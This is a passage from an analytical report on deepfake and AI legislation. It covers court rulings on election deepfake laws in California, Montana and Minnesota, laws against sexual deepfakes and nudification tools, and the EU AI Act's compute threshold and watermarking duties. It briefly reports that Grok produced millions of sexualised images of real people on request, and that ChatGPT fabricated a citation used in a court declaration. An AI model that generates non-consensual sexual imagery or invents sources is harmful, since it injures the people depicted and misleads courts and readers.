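California had more evidence of harm than it had in 2019. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) begins with the New Hampshire call, then cites a 2023 video in which Biden seemed to announce a world war and the return of the draft, and images from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign that showed Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci. The state argued that AB 2839 did not make it an arbiter of truth, because the law covered only knowing and malicious distribution of media showing things that indisputably never happened.

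### Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls makes political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was one. Kohls sued on the day Newsom signed the bills. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked AB 2839 on 2 October, about a month before the presidential election, and later issued a final ruling for Kohls and two other plaintiffs in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

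Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It covered only certain topics, such as candidates and ballots. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate or undermined confidence in a result, but not fakes that did the opposite. A fake video of a mayor rescuing a child from a river would have been legal, while one of the same mayor walking past the child might not. The law also let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters show labelled fakes, and it exempted broadcasters and websites from damages. The legislature had also protected broadcasters in 2019, after they objected to the bill, but such exemptions count against a law in court.

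Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. California argued that the law resembled defamation and fraud law, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez replied that AB 2839, unlike fraud law, did not require anyone to have relied on the lie or suffered for it. Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let almost any recipient sue over a fake, even if the defendant had only reposted it. He thought this would invite malicious lawsuits.

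Mendez also objected to the words "reasonably likely". He wrote that a ban on content that might cause harm was "speculative and prophylactic", while the traditional exceptions usually require proof of a specific harm or of a benefit to the speaker. He also found that the phrase made the law unconstitutionally vague. He gave the example of a satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and repel other voters, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. When Mendez asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, although the state had argued earlier that a voter might have believed the video was real.

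This problem particularly affects laws written against predicted harms. The legislature predicted that deepfakes would damage elections, and the law it wrote required anyone sharing a clip to guess first how it would affect other people's votes.

Mendez's objection to punishing likely harm is more convincing against AB 2839 than as a general rule. Perjury is a crime even if nobody believes the witness, and a state can't easily rerun an election after proving that a fake changed it. But a court can recognise perjury without predicting its effect, because the offence is a lie under oath about something relevant. AB 2839 had no equally firm test for which clips would harm a candidate.

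Mendez agreed with California that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest, and he cited the New Hampshire call as an actual example. The state's expert had also presented research suggesting that such fakes could lead people not to vote. A record of real cases was enough to prove that the state had a reason to act, but not that this law was the least restrictive way to do so.

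Mendez pointed to alternatives such as existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright, public education, and fact-checking. The state's expert testified that fakes spread too fast for governments to counter them. The plaintiffs' expert answered that Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and X's chatbot Grok were already countering them. Mendez held that California had not shown that such alternatives would fail. As with filters under the Child Online Protection Act, the burden of proof decided the question. People's use of these tools does not show that corrections reach most voters before they vote.

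The requirement to label satire also failed in court. The label had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The requirement would have failed even without the size rule, because the law would then have required labels on satire but not on fakes meant to deceive.

His order stops the state from enforcing AB 2839 only against Kohls, fellow humorist Kelly Chang Rickert and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. It does not protect other Californians, though they can cite his reasoning if the state or an offended viewer sues them.

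### Why AB 2655 fell to Section 230

AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged it. Judge Mendez ruled for them at a hearing on 5 August 2025, and the court issued its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) on 20 August.

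Mendez decided the case under Section 230, not on free speech grounds. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and a duty to take down a user's video would make the service legally responsible for that video as a publisher. Because this settled the case, he did not rule on the companies' other claims.

The order bars enforcement only against X and Rumble, but it also declares that applying AB 2655 to any such service would violate Section 230. Only Congress can change Section 230, so California could not have fixed this conflict with better definitions or more evidence of harm. AB 730 had avoided it by leaving platforms' protection intact.

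### The Montana flyers

Montana's SB 25 covered still images as well as video. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content.

The first known dispute was over printed flyers. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a political committee called Accountability in State Government altered photographs of candidates for its flyers by adding pride flags, preferred pronouns and other details. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who told the committee he was investigating and gave it a deadline to respond. In May 2026 the committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued.

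Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September, seven weeks before the general election. The commissioner had said he would dismiss the complaints, but Watters ruled that this did not end the case. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she found the plaintiffs had good reason to fear enforcement against the advertisements they planned for the autumn. Like Mendez, she accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough.

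The judge protected only Bartel and the committee, citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect people who have not sued. Another Montana group that posted the same flyer would have to sue for the same protection. A law can therefore keep deterring people who can't afford a lawyer even after a judge has found it probably unconstitutional.

The flyers partly resemble the predicted harm. Someone tried to change votes by using software to give voters a false picture of a candidate, and a voter could have believed that the candidate had posed with the flag. SB 25's drafters had also avoided the gap that the Phelan mailer exposed in the Texas law.

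In other respects the case differs greatly from the last-minute fake that legislators feared in 2019. The Montana committee was known, so the candidates could name it in their complaints, and the flyers appeared early enough for the commissioner to open an investigation in April. The flyers also carried an old message to conservative voters, that an opponent is too liberal on gender and sexuality. A campaign can make the same claim in a headline or a cartoon, and the First Amendment strongly protects both.

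The added flag makes the accusation look like evidence, so the candidates had a real grievance. But the deception is closer to a misleading campaign photograph than to a forged confession. By widening the law enough to cover flyers, Montana brought it closer to regulating ordinary political insults, where courts are least willing to let the government intervene.

### Minnesota: in force and undecided

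Minnesota's law dates from May 2023, before the New Hampshire call. As set out in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), the law covers any recording, image or other "technological representation" so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. It makes it a crime to spread one within 90 days of an election, without the consent of the person shown, in order to injure a candidate or influence the result.

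In 2024 the legislature extended the ban to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the whole period after absentee voting begins. This dealt with the early-voting problem that Vikki Goodwin's complaint later exposed in Texas. The amendment also strips state and local candidates who break the law of their nomination or office. According to FindLaw, a first offence carries up to 90 days in jail and a fine of up to $1,000.

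Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, challenged this law too. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls could not sue, because a video labelled as parody is not a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, because she had shared the video without a label and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator had thought it realistic. But the court refused her an injunction because she had waited more than 16 months to request one against a law she had voted for. It left the constitutional question to the trial court.

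On this reading, Kohls's post was legal and Franson's repost of the same video was arguably a crime. The legislature had imagined a deceiver who sends out a fake knowing it will mislead. Here the maker told viewers the video was a joke, and the label disappeared as other people passed it on. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls and Franson, objected that the statute depends only on how realistic a video is and has no exception for a label beside it. The court's reading protects parody better than the text alone, but satirists still have to rely on other courts agreeing with it.

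The Eighth Circuit declined to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page it has since updated, reports that the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with X Corp.'s. The same page reports that one of the state's experts submitted a declaration that free speech could not counteract deepfakes, but it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented. The judge excluded the whole declaration. If the law faces strict scrutiny, Minnesota will need evidence that free speech cannot counteract deepfakes.

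X sued Minnesota in 2025, arguing that its deepfake law violated the Constitution and conflicted with Section 230. In July, Judge Laura Provinzino paused the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit had ruled but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December she dismissed that claim because X had not shown that the law threatened the company. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, X's lawyer conceded that the company does not itself spread deepfakes to injure a candidate or sway an election. X has since amended its case. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the attorney general has asked the court to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution.

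California's AB 2655 gave X a clear right to sue because it imposed duties on platforms. Minnesota's law depends on the intentions of the person who spreads the fake, so a company that hosts posts regardless of why users made them has trouble showing that the law puts it at risk. This has protected the law from challenge, but it also means that X may have little duty under it to remove anything.

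### Wording that might pass

The California and Montana rulings leave states with a recognised reason to regulate election deepfakes, but states still have to find a narrower way to do it. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez suggested several, though he did not promise that any would succeed.

A state could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting. Such statements are easy to check and have little value as opinion. The ban could cover text messages as well as cloned voices. A fake county clerk who announces that voting has moved to Wednesday would clearly break it. The New Hampshire call is a less clear case. It falsely implied that voting in January would use up a vote for November, but its maker could say it was only advice. A ban limited to falsehoods that actually interfere with voting would require proof that someone stayed home because of the call.

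Mendez also suggested allowing lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. AB 730 already lets only candidates sue, which may be why legislative staff did not think it was at risk, but it does not require them to prove actual harm.

Disclosure rules are not clearly safer in court than bans, even though they seem milder. California argued that its label should face the more lenient test that courts apply to rules on who paid for a campaign advertisement. Mendez rejected this, and Montana's disclosure law failed at the preliminary stage. Both laws were also flawed because they singled out certain messages or speakers. Requiring a short label on every realistic fake of a candidate, flattering or hostile, would avoid that flaw but still compel speech. The Montana committee would probably have objected to printing such a label beside the flag.

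The remaining option is to pass nothing new and rely on defamation law, which already covers a fake that damages a candidate's reputation, whatever software produced it. Courts have long experience with its limits. It would do little about the New Hampshire call, which did not accuse Biden of anything. It is also slow, so a candidate defamed by a fake the weekend before the vote could win damages only long after the winner took office.

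## Laws on sexual deepfakes, from distributors to toolmakers

Sexual deepfakes were already common online in 2019, unlike the election fakes that Texas and California legislated against that year. Virginia and California passed laws against sexual deepfakes too, but they still had to guess what form the harm would take next. Both laws dealt with people who spread fake pornography, at a time when most known victims were celebrities. Websites and phone apps then let users make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph in seconds. Legislators have since turned to the platforms that host such pictures and the companies behind the tools. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools took effect on 1 August 2026, but a federal appeals court put it on hold on 2 October.

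### What Deeptrace counted

The best-known early figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, published in autumn 2019 by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. It found that 96% of the deepfake videos it counted were pornographic. The count covered websites devoted to deepfake pornography, ordinary pornography sites and YouTube, and reached 14,678 videos, 84% more than seven months earlier. The specialist sites held 13,254 of them and the ordinary pornography sites 802. The pornographic videos showed only women, nearly all of them entertainers.

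Deeptrace's count left out still images and anything people shared in private messages, and the company had a commercial interest in the problem. Including private fakes of acquaintances would probably have raised the share of deepfakes that were sexual, though, so the main finding seems sound.

The percentage is still cited even though the research behind it is out of date. In February 2026 RAINN, which runs a national sexual assault hotline, told Minnesota legislators that 96% of manipulated images in 2023 were sexual and non-consensual. That is so close to Deeptrace's number that it may be the old figure with a later date attached.

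### Virginia's amendment and AB 602

Virginia already punished people who spread real nude pictures of someone to harass them. In 2019, HB 2678 extended the offence to fakes that used a recognisable person's image. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant disseminated or sold the picture maliciously, and with intent to "coerce, harass, or intimidate" the person shown. Mirell and Geller (2019), in *Tracking Early State Legislative Efforts To Curb Deepfakes*, predicted that victims would find this hard to show. A boy who passes round a fake nude of a classmate because he thinks it is funny may not intend to do any of these things.

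California's AB 602 instead let victims sue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn*, someone who made the material and intentionally published it or made it available to the public was liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person shown had not consented. Someone who merely passed it on was liable only if they actually knew. A victim could claim between $1,500 and $30,000 without proving financial loss, or up to $150,000 if the defendant had acted with malice. Labelling the video as fake was no defence, unlike under the state's election law.

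The wording of AB 602 reflects who the victims were in 2019. Mirell and Geller, who had worked on the bill's legal analysis for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, note that its caps on damages match those in copyright law. The act protected people who appeared to give "a performance they did not actually perform". It also defined sexually explicit material as part of an "audiovisual work", which in copyright law means a series of images, so it is doubtful whether a single fake photograph counted.

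A sign that photographs would matter came in June 2019, days before Virginia's amendment took effect and months before Governor Newsom signed AB 602. An anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an early nudification app that worked on photographs of women. The programmer withdrew it within days, but copies spread. Users needed no skill or existing video, and the woman pictured did not have to be famous.

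### Classmates, friends and Grok

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarises the evidence Minnesota legislators heard in February 2026 about harm done with such tools. Three women testified that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of others, in one case from a family photo on a private Facebook account. One of them, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work. The committee also received reports of boys in several states who had made fake nudes from pictures of girls in their class and shown them round in the lunchroom or on the school bus.

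The brief cites large usage figures, such as 200 million visits to 16 "nudify" websites in the first half of 2024, but they are second-hand and measure visits rather than victims. Surveys give a better idea of how many people are affected. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, questioned 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a March 2025 report, and about one in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In February 2026 UNICEF published an estimate, based on a study in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had been victims of sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Both figures rely on what young people told interviewers, so they miss victims who never learned that a picture exists.

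The most public episode began in late December 2025, when X started to let users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of the images that Grok had produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised pictures in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so this is not an estimate of fake nudes. X restricted the feature in mid-January after regulators in several countries objected.

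The earlier laws fit this case poorly. The user typed a sentence, xAI's software made the picture, and X published it, so it was unclear who had "created" or "disclosed" it. Most of the bikini pictures also lacked the nudity these laws usually require.

### From distributor to toolmaker

Lawmakers have extended liability step by step, from the person who spreads a fake to the company whose software makes it.

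| Law | Who can be liable | What must go wrong | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Anyone who spreads or sells the picture | Malice, and intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | A year in jail and a $2,500 fine |
| California AB 602, 2019 | Anyone who discloses it | Disclosure despite knowing there was no consent; a maker need only have had reason to know | $150,000 in statutory damages |
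| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Publishers and platforms | Knowing publication, or failure to remove a reported picture | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms |
| Minnesota HF 1606, 2026 | Owners and advertisers of tools | A user manages to nudify a picture, or someone advertises a tool for it | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| EU ban, 2026 | Toolmakers and users | A tool meant for the purpose, a tool without reasonable safeguards, or use for the purpose | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, if higher |

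### The 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without consent. It covers "digital forgeries" made with AI or any other technological means, if a reasonable person could not tell them from real pictures. Since May 2026, platforms have had to run a complaints system, remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. A state law that imposes similar duties risks conflicting with Section 230, as California's law on election deepfakes did.

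The act was first enforced against individuals. In April 2026, James Strahler, an Ohio man who had made sexual fakes of women and children, became the first person convicted under it. Platforms' removal duty has been in force for only about half a year, too short a time to judge whether they are meeting it.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object mainly to the removal duty. The 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a complaint, and the act gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest the complaint. A platform risks a penalty for wrongly leaving a picture up but faces no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith, so its safest policy is to remove whatever anyone reports, such as a news photograph of a topless protest. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for laws against non-consensual images, supported the criminal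 ban but criticised the removal duty as open to abuse. Trump told Congress he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online", which gave critics an example of how it might be abused.

These objections concern pictures that are not intimate or not fake, and better complaint rules could meet many of them. But a removal duty works only after somebody finds the picture, and no redrafting can change that. RAINN's material for Minnesota described a woman who did not know for more than seven months that fakes of her were on several pornography sites, where each had gained hundreds of thousands of views.

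### The person who makes the picture

Molly Kelley, another woman who testified in Minnesota, argues that the law should apply before an image is shared. "The harm here is at creation," she told reporters in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. Other victims also pointed out that existing laws covered only sharing. A man who makes nude deepfakes from photographs of 80 acquaintances and keeps them on his laptop may not have broken Virginia's law, AB 602 or the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

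Since February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. The Seventh Circuit's ruling on private possession of obscene AI images suggests that an American law of this kind would face harder constitutional questions when nobody else sees the picture. Police also seldom learn what is on a private laptop, but a ban on tools avoids the need to catch each user.

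### What Minnesota banned

*Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, as enacted by the Minnesota Legislature, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. Nudifying means altering or generating an image of an identifiable individual to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that individual. The act also bans advertising such services. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

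The bill became more precise before it passed. An earlier version, the Minnesota Senate's *S.F. No. 1119* (2025), joined the two halves of the definition with "or", so a crude cartoon might have met it. The enacted act uses "and", so both halves must be met. An earlier version of the 2026 bill made $500,000 the minimum penalty, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *H.F. 1606*, while the final act makes it the maximum.

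The act does not use the words "artificial intelligence". It exempts tools that need a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. The exemption protects ordinary photo-editing software without naming any product, and a program that later gains a one-click undressing button would lose it automatically. A generator that people download and run at home is a harder case, because a judge would have to decide how much skill it takes to install the generator and write a good description.

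Other parts of the definition are broad. The act's list of intimate parts comes from Minnesota's sexual assault law, where it concerns touching and includes the inner thigh. The definition might therefore cover images in which Grok puts a clothed woman in a bikini, which made up much of what happened in January. It might also cover an image a man requests of himself in swimming trunks, because the act has no exception for consent. The act has no exception for satire either. Reason's *Minnesota's nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) raises both problems.

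### xAI v. Ellison

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. In *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law for the length of the case.

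A court deciding on such an injunction considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm in the meantime that money can't repair, and how that harm compares with the harm to others and to the public. Frank relied mainly on the second factor, reasoning that xAI's delay suggested it did not fear irreparable harm and that the company had not shown it would soon lose money or users. He also thought the public interest favoured the state "steeply". He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), and left them for later.

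xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported, but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit did so in a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law for a challenger who had waited 16 months. Without reasons, nobody can tell whether the judges now thought xAI likely to win or merely saw three months as less of a delay.

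MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold. But xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement only against itself, so the order may not protect other companies. The appeal was undecided in early November.

It is still unsettled whether the ban restricts speech. Minnesota says the ban regulates a tool, and it cites court rulings that upheld the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on decryption code because the code had a function as well as expressive content. On that view, the law has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, the test the Supreme Court applied to Texas's age checks in 2025. Minnesota also argues that xAI can't invoke its users' right to make such pictures, since xAI forbids users to make them and has sued some who did. xAI agrees that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading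 fake nudes without consent, but says the law restricts images because of what they show and so has to pass strict scrutiny.

Minnesota's argument would be stronger if the law covered only tools built for undressing people in images. Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, also makes landscapes and cartoons, and the law restricts which pictures it may produce. The law's definition depends on what a viewer would see and believe, so a judge has to look at the image to decide whether the company broke the law.

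### The case against banning tools

xAI's other main objection is that the law imposes strict liability. A company can owe a penalty even if it did not know or intend that a user would make the picture, and even if it had installed safeguards. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

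The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court struck down the ordinance because cautious booksellers would sell only books they had read, and the public would lose lawful ones too. An owner who risks $500,000 each time an image generator fails has the same reason to make it refuse doubtful requests, such as one for a medical drawing based on a patient's photograph.

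xAI said it had responded to Minnesota's law by disabling nudification for users in the state, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts there had risen by more than 10% (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). The figure does not show how many of the affected requests were harmless. But the response does show that a toolmaker can change its product for one state within weeks, which weakens the claim that compliance is impractical.

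A tool ban may mainly restrain well-known companies that already have some safeguards, because small operators abroad may ignore a Minnesota penalty. When FOX 9 tried to make sexual deepfakes, Grok refused, while some other apps still produced them. The state can reply that Grok reached more people in 11 days than an obscure website would, and that well-known companies are the ones it can bring to court.

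The US Justice Department raised a different objection in August. It took no position on the injunction but complained that the act went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The act does go further, but the gap is the one Kelley complained about, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish making a picture.

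### The European ban

An amendment to the EU's AI Act introduced a ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026. The version lawmakers agreed in May covers AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. No one may put such a system on the EU market to make this content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and no one may use a system to make such material.

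The test of reasonable safety measures addresses xAI's main complaint about Minnesota's approach, because a company that took reasonable measures to prevent abuse is not liable for every user who gets round them. The standard can also rise as safeguards improve. Its weakness is that companies and regulators must argue about what is reasonable, whereas Minnesota would only have to prove that the tool made the picture. The EU ban also requires a lack of consent, so a man who uses an app to undress a photograph of himself does not make the app unlawful. There is no enforcement record yet.

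### Did the 2019 laws fail?

Neither state's law could have stopped the spread of nudification apps, because neither applied to the companies that made them. AB 602 was also written too narrowly around fake films of entertainers. It was of little use to a schoolgirl whose classmate had shown a fake photograph to six friends, since she would have had to argue that the photograph was an audiovisual work and that the six friends were the public. According to testimony from RAINN, more than half of victims do not know who made the pictures, which would have left many with nobody to sue.

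But the older laws were still useful. Virginia's section covers pictures "created by any means whatsoever", so it applies to a Grok image as well as to a doctored photograph, though its reach is limited by the need to prove malice and intent. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, relying partly on California's existing laws against sexual deepfakes, and several of the sites went offline.

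In 2025 California extended AB 602 with AB 621, which lets victims sue people who knowingly help make or spread the material, including companies that keep supplying services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what it does. The amendment also raised the maximum statutory damages to $250,000. California could add these defendants without starting again because the 2019 act had already defined consent and specified which newsworthy material was exempt. Texas has also passed a law against operators of nudification services, while Florida and Utah require platforms to remove intimate pictures on request, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

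AB 602 had no expiry date to force a review, unlike the state's election deepfake law, but the legislature rewrote it once there were victims who could describe what the first version had missed.

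## The EU AI Act: a 2021 draft and what came after it

Most of the laws described so far dealt with one kind of harm, but the European Union tried to regulate AI in general. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products did a single job such as scoring loan applications. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to add a chapter for AI that can do many jobs. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In July 2026, an amendment postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems six days before they were due to apply.

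### Sorting AI by purpose

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including some in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and required their makers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Makers of chatbots only had to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine, and makers of most other systems had no new duties.

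Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, explains that the drafters avoided narrow technical terms so that these categories would survive changes in the technology. But the categories assumed that every system has a specific purpose. Under the draft, software sold to rank job applicants would be high-risk, and the company selling it would have to test and document it. A recruiter could get much the same ranking by pasting 200 CVs into ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant. Schrepel points out that a single model can diagnose an illness, which is high-risk, and write a story, which is not. He concludes that no amount of flexible interpretation could have fitted such a model into the draft.

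Some legislators had noticed the gap before ChatGPT made it obvious. The governments of the member states worked on rules for general-purpose systems during 2022 and included them in the common position they adopted on 6 December, a week after ChatGPT's release. They left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties would apply to such systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Negotiators agreed on the final version that December.

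The final Act added Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models whatever they are used for. Every company that offers one must document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, the company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A business that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, takes on the duties of a high-risk system's maker.

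Schrepel thinks this repair succeeded only because the Act was still a draft when ChatGPT appeared. That is a little overstated, since the EU can amend a finished law and did so in 2026 in about eight months. But that amendment mostly changed dates, and adding a new chapter would probably have taken longer.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in other software with little supervision, may again be hard to fit into the Act's categories. Schrepel cites work arguing that an agent able to exceed its maker's purpose undermines any classification by purpose. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the Commission's help desk for the Act thinks agents need no category of their own because the existing definitions cover them. That settles whether the Act applies, but not how to classify an agent that both books flights and screens job applicants.

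### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Negotiators chose to identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 12 days to do that many. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it.

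The threshold relied on a forecast that ability would keep rising with training computation. This was a fair assumption in 2023, because developers had made their largest gains by training bigger models on more data. Computation was also a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas people disagree about how to measure ability. The threshold was close to outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time. The Act's preamble describes computation as only "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do.

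That approximation has become weaker as developers have found other ways to improve models. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Under the preamble, the total includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including reinforcement learning. But every operation has the same weight, although some kinds of training add far more ability than others. Suppose company A uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model to predict text. Company B uses 5 × 10²⁴ for the same purpose and another 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, for a total of 6 × 10²⁴. The presumption covers A's model but not B's, even if B's solves harder problems.

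The count of training computation excludes computation at the time of use. Developers now let a model reason for minutes or hours before it answers, or run many copies on one problem. A model that misses a security flaw in ten seconds may find it after working for a day, but its training total is the same in both cases.

The threshold will also become too broad as chips get cheaper. The presumption is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but more companies will pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations in training with models that are no longer close to the best.

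The Commission can change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which is a rule it writes itself that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. According to Uuk's summary of the help desk's guidance, a model's autonomy and use of tools may decide whether the Commission designates it. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

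A new threshold would solve the problem of cheaper chips, but not the other two. Lowering it to 5 × 10²⁴ would cover company B's model along with many weaker ones that nobody worries about, and it still would not count computation at the time of use. To account for that computation, the Commission would have to rely on other indicators or on designation. But a company below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission must find out about its model some other way before designating it.

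The threshold is therefore tied too closely to one way of building AI, but the legislators expected it to become outdated and made it easy to replace. Utah's legislators built their assumption about encryption into the structure of the whole act, and their successors eventually had to repeal it.

### The duty to mark AI-generated content

The 2021 draft required people who published deepfake images, audio or video to disclose that they were artificial. Article 50 of the final Act also requires the makers of AI systems to mark their output, now including text, so that software can detect it. A Parliament briefing, *Generative AI and watermarking*, attributed such rules to the fear that criminals and others could deceive people more easily as AI output became harder to tell from human work.

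Before the duty applied, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *The AI Act’s AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep in the Quest* (2024) that making a watermark harder to remove usually means changing the content more, and that one system may be unable to read another's watermark. The second point has proved right for text, where a company's detector recognises only that company's watermark.

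Article 50 began to apply to new systems on 2 August 2026. About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but GeekWire reports that only 82 signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. For images, companies can attach a signed record of origin to the file or hide a pattern in the pixels. Text is harder to mark, because copying it into an email leaves the file's record behind. Google already marked the text of its Gemini models, and in August Anthropic announced that it would mark text from its Claude models worldwide. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not announced a method for text by mid-August.

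Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey". A random number normally decides between them, but the watermark uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. The text reads the same, and anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

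The mark is easier to detect reliably in longer passages. Suppose, as a simplification, that each choice is between two equally good words. A person writing without the key will match it half the time by chance. About one in 1,024 unmarked passages with ten such choices will match completely, which is too many for a university that checks thousands of essays. In a passage with 200 choices, unmarked text will match about 100 times and rarely more than 120. If someone rewrites half of a marked passage of that length, about 150 choices will still match, so light editing does not remove the mark.

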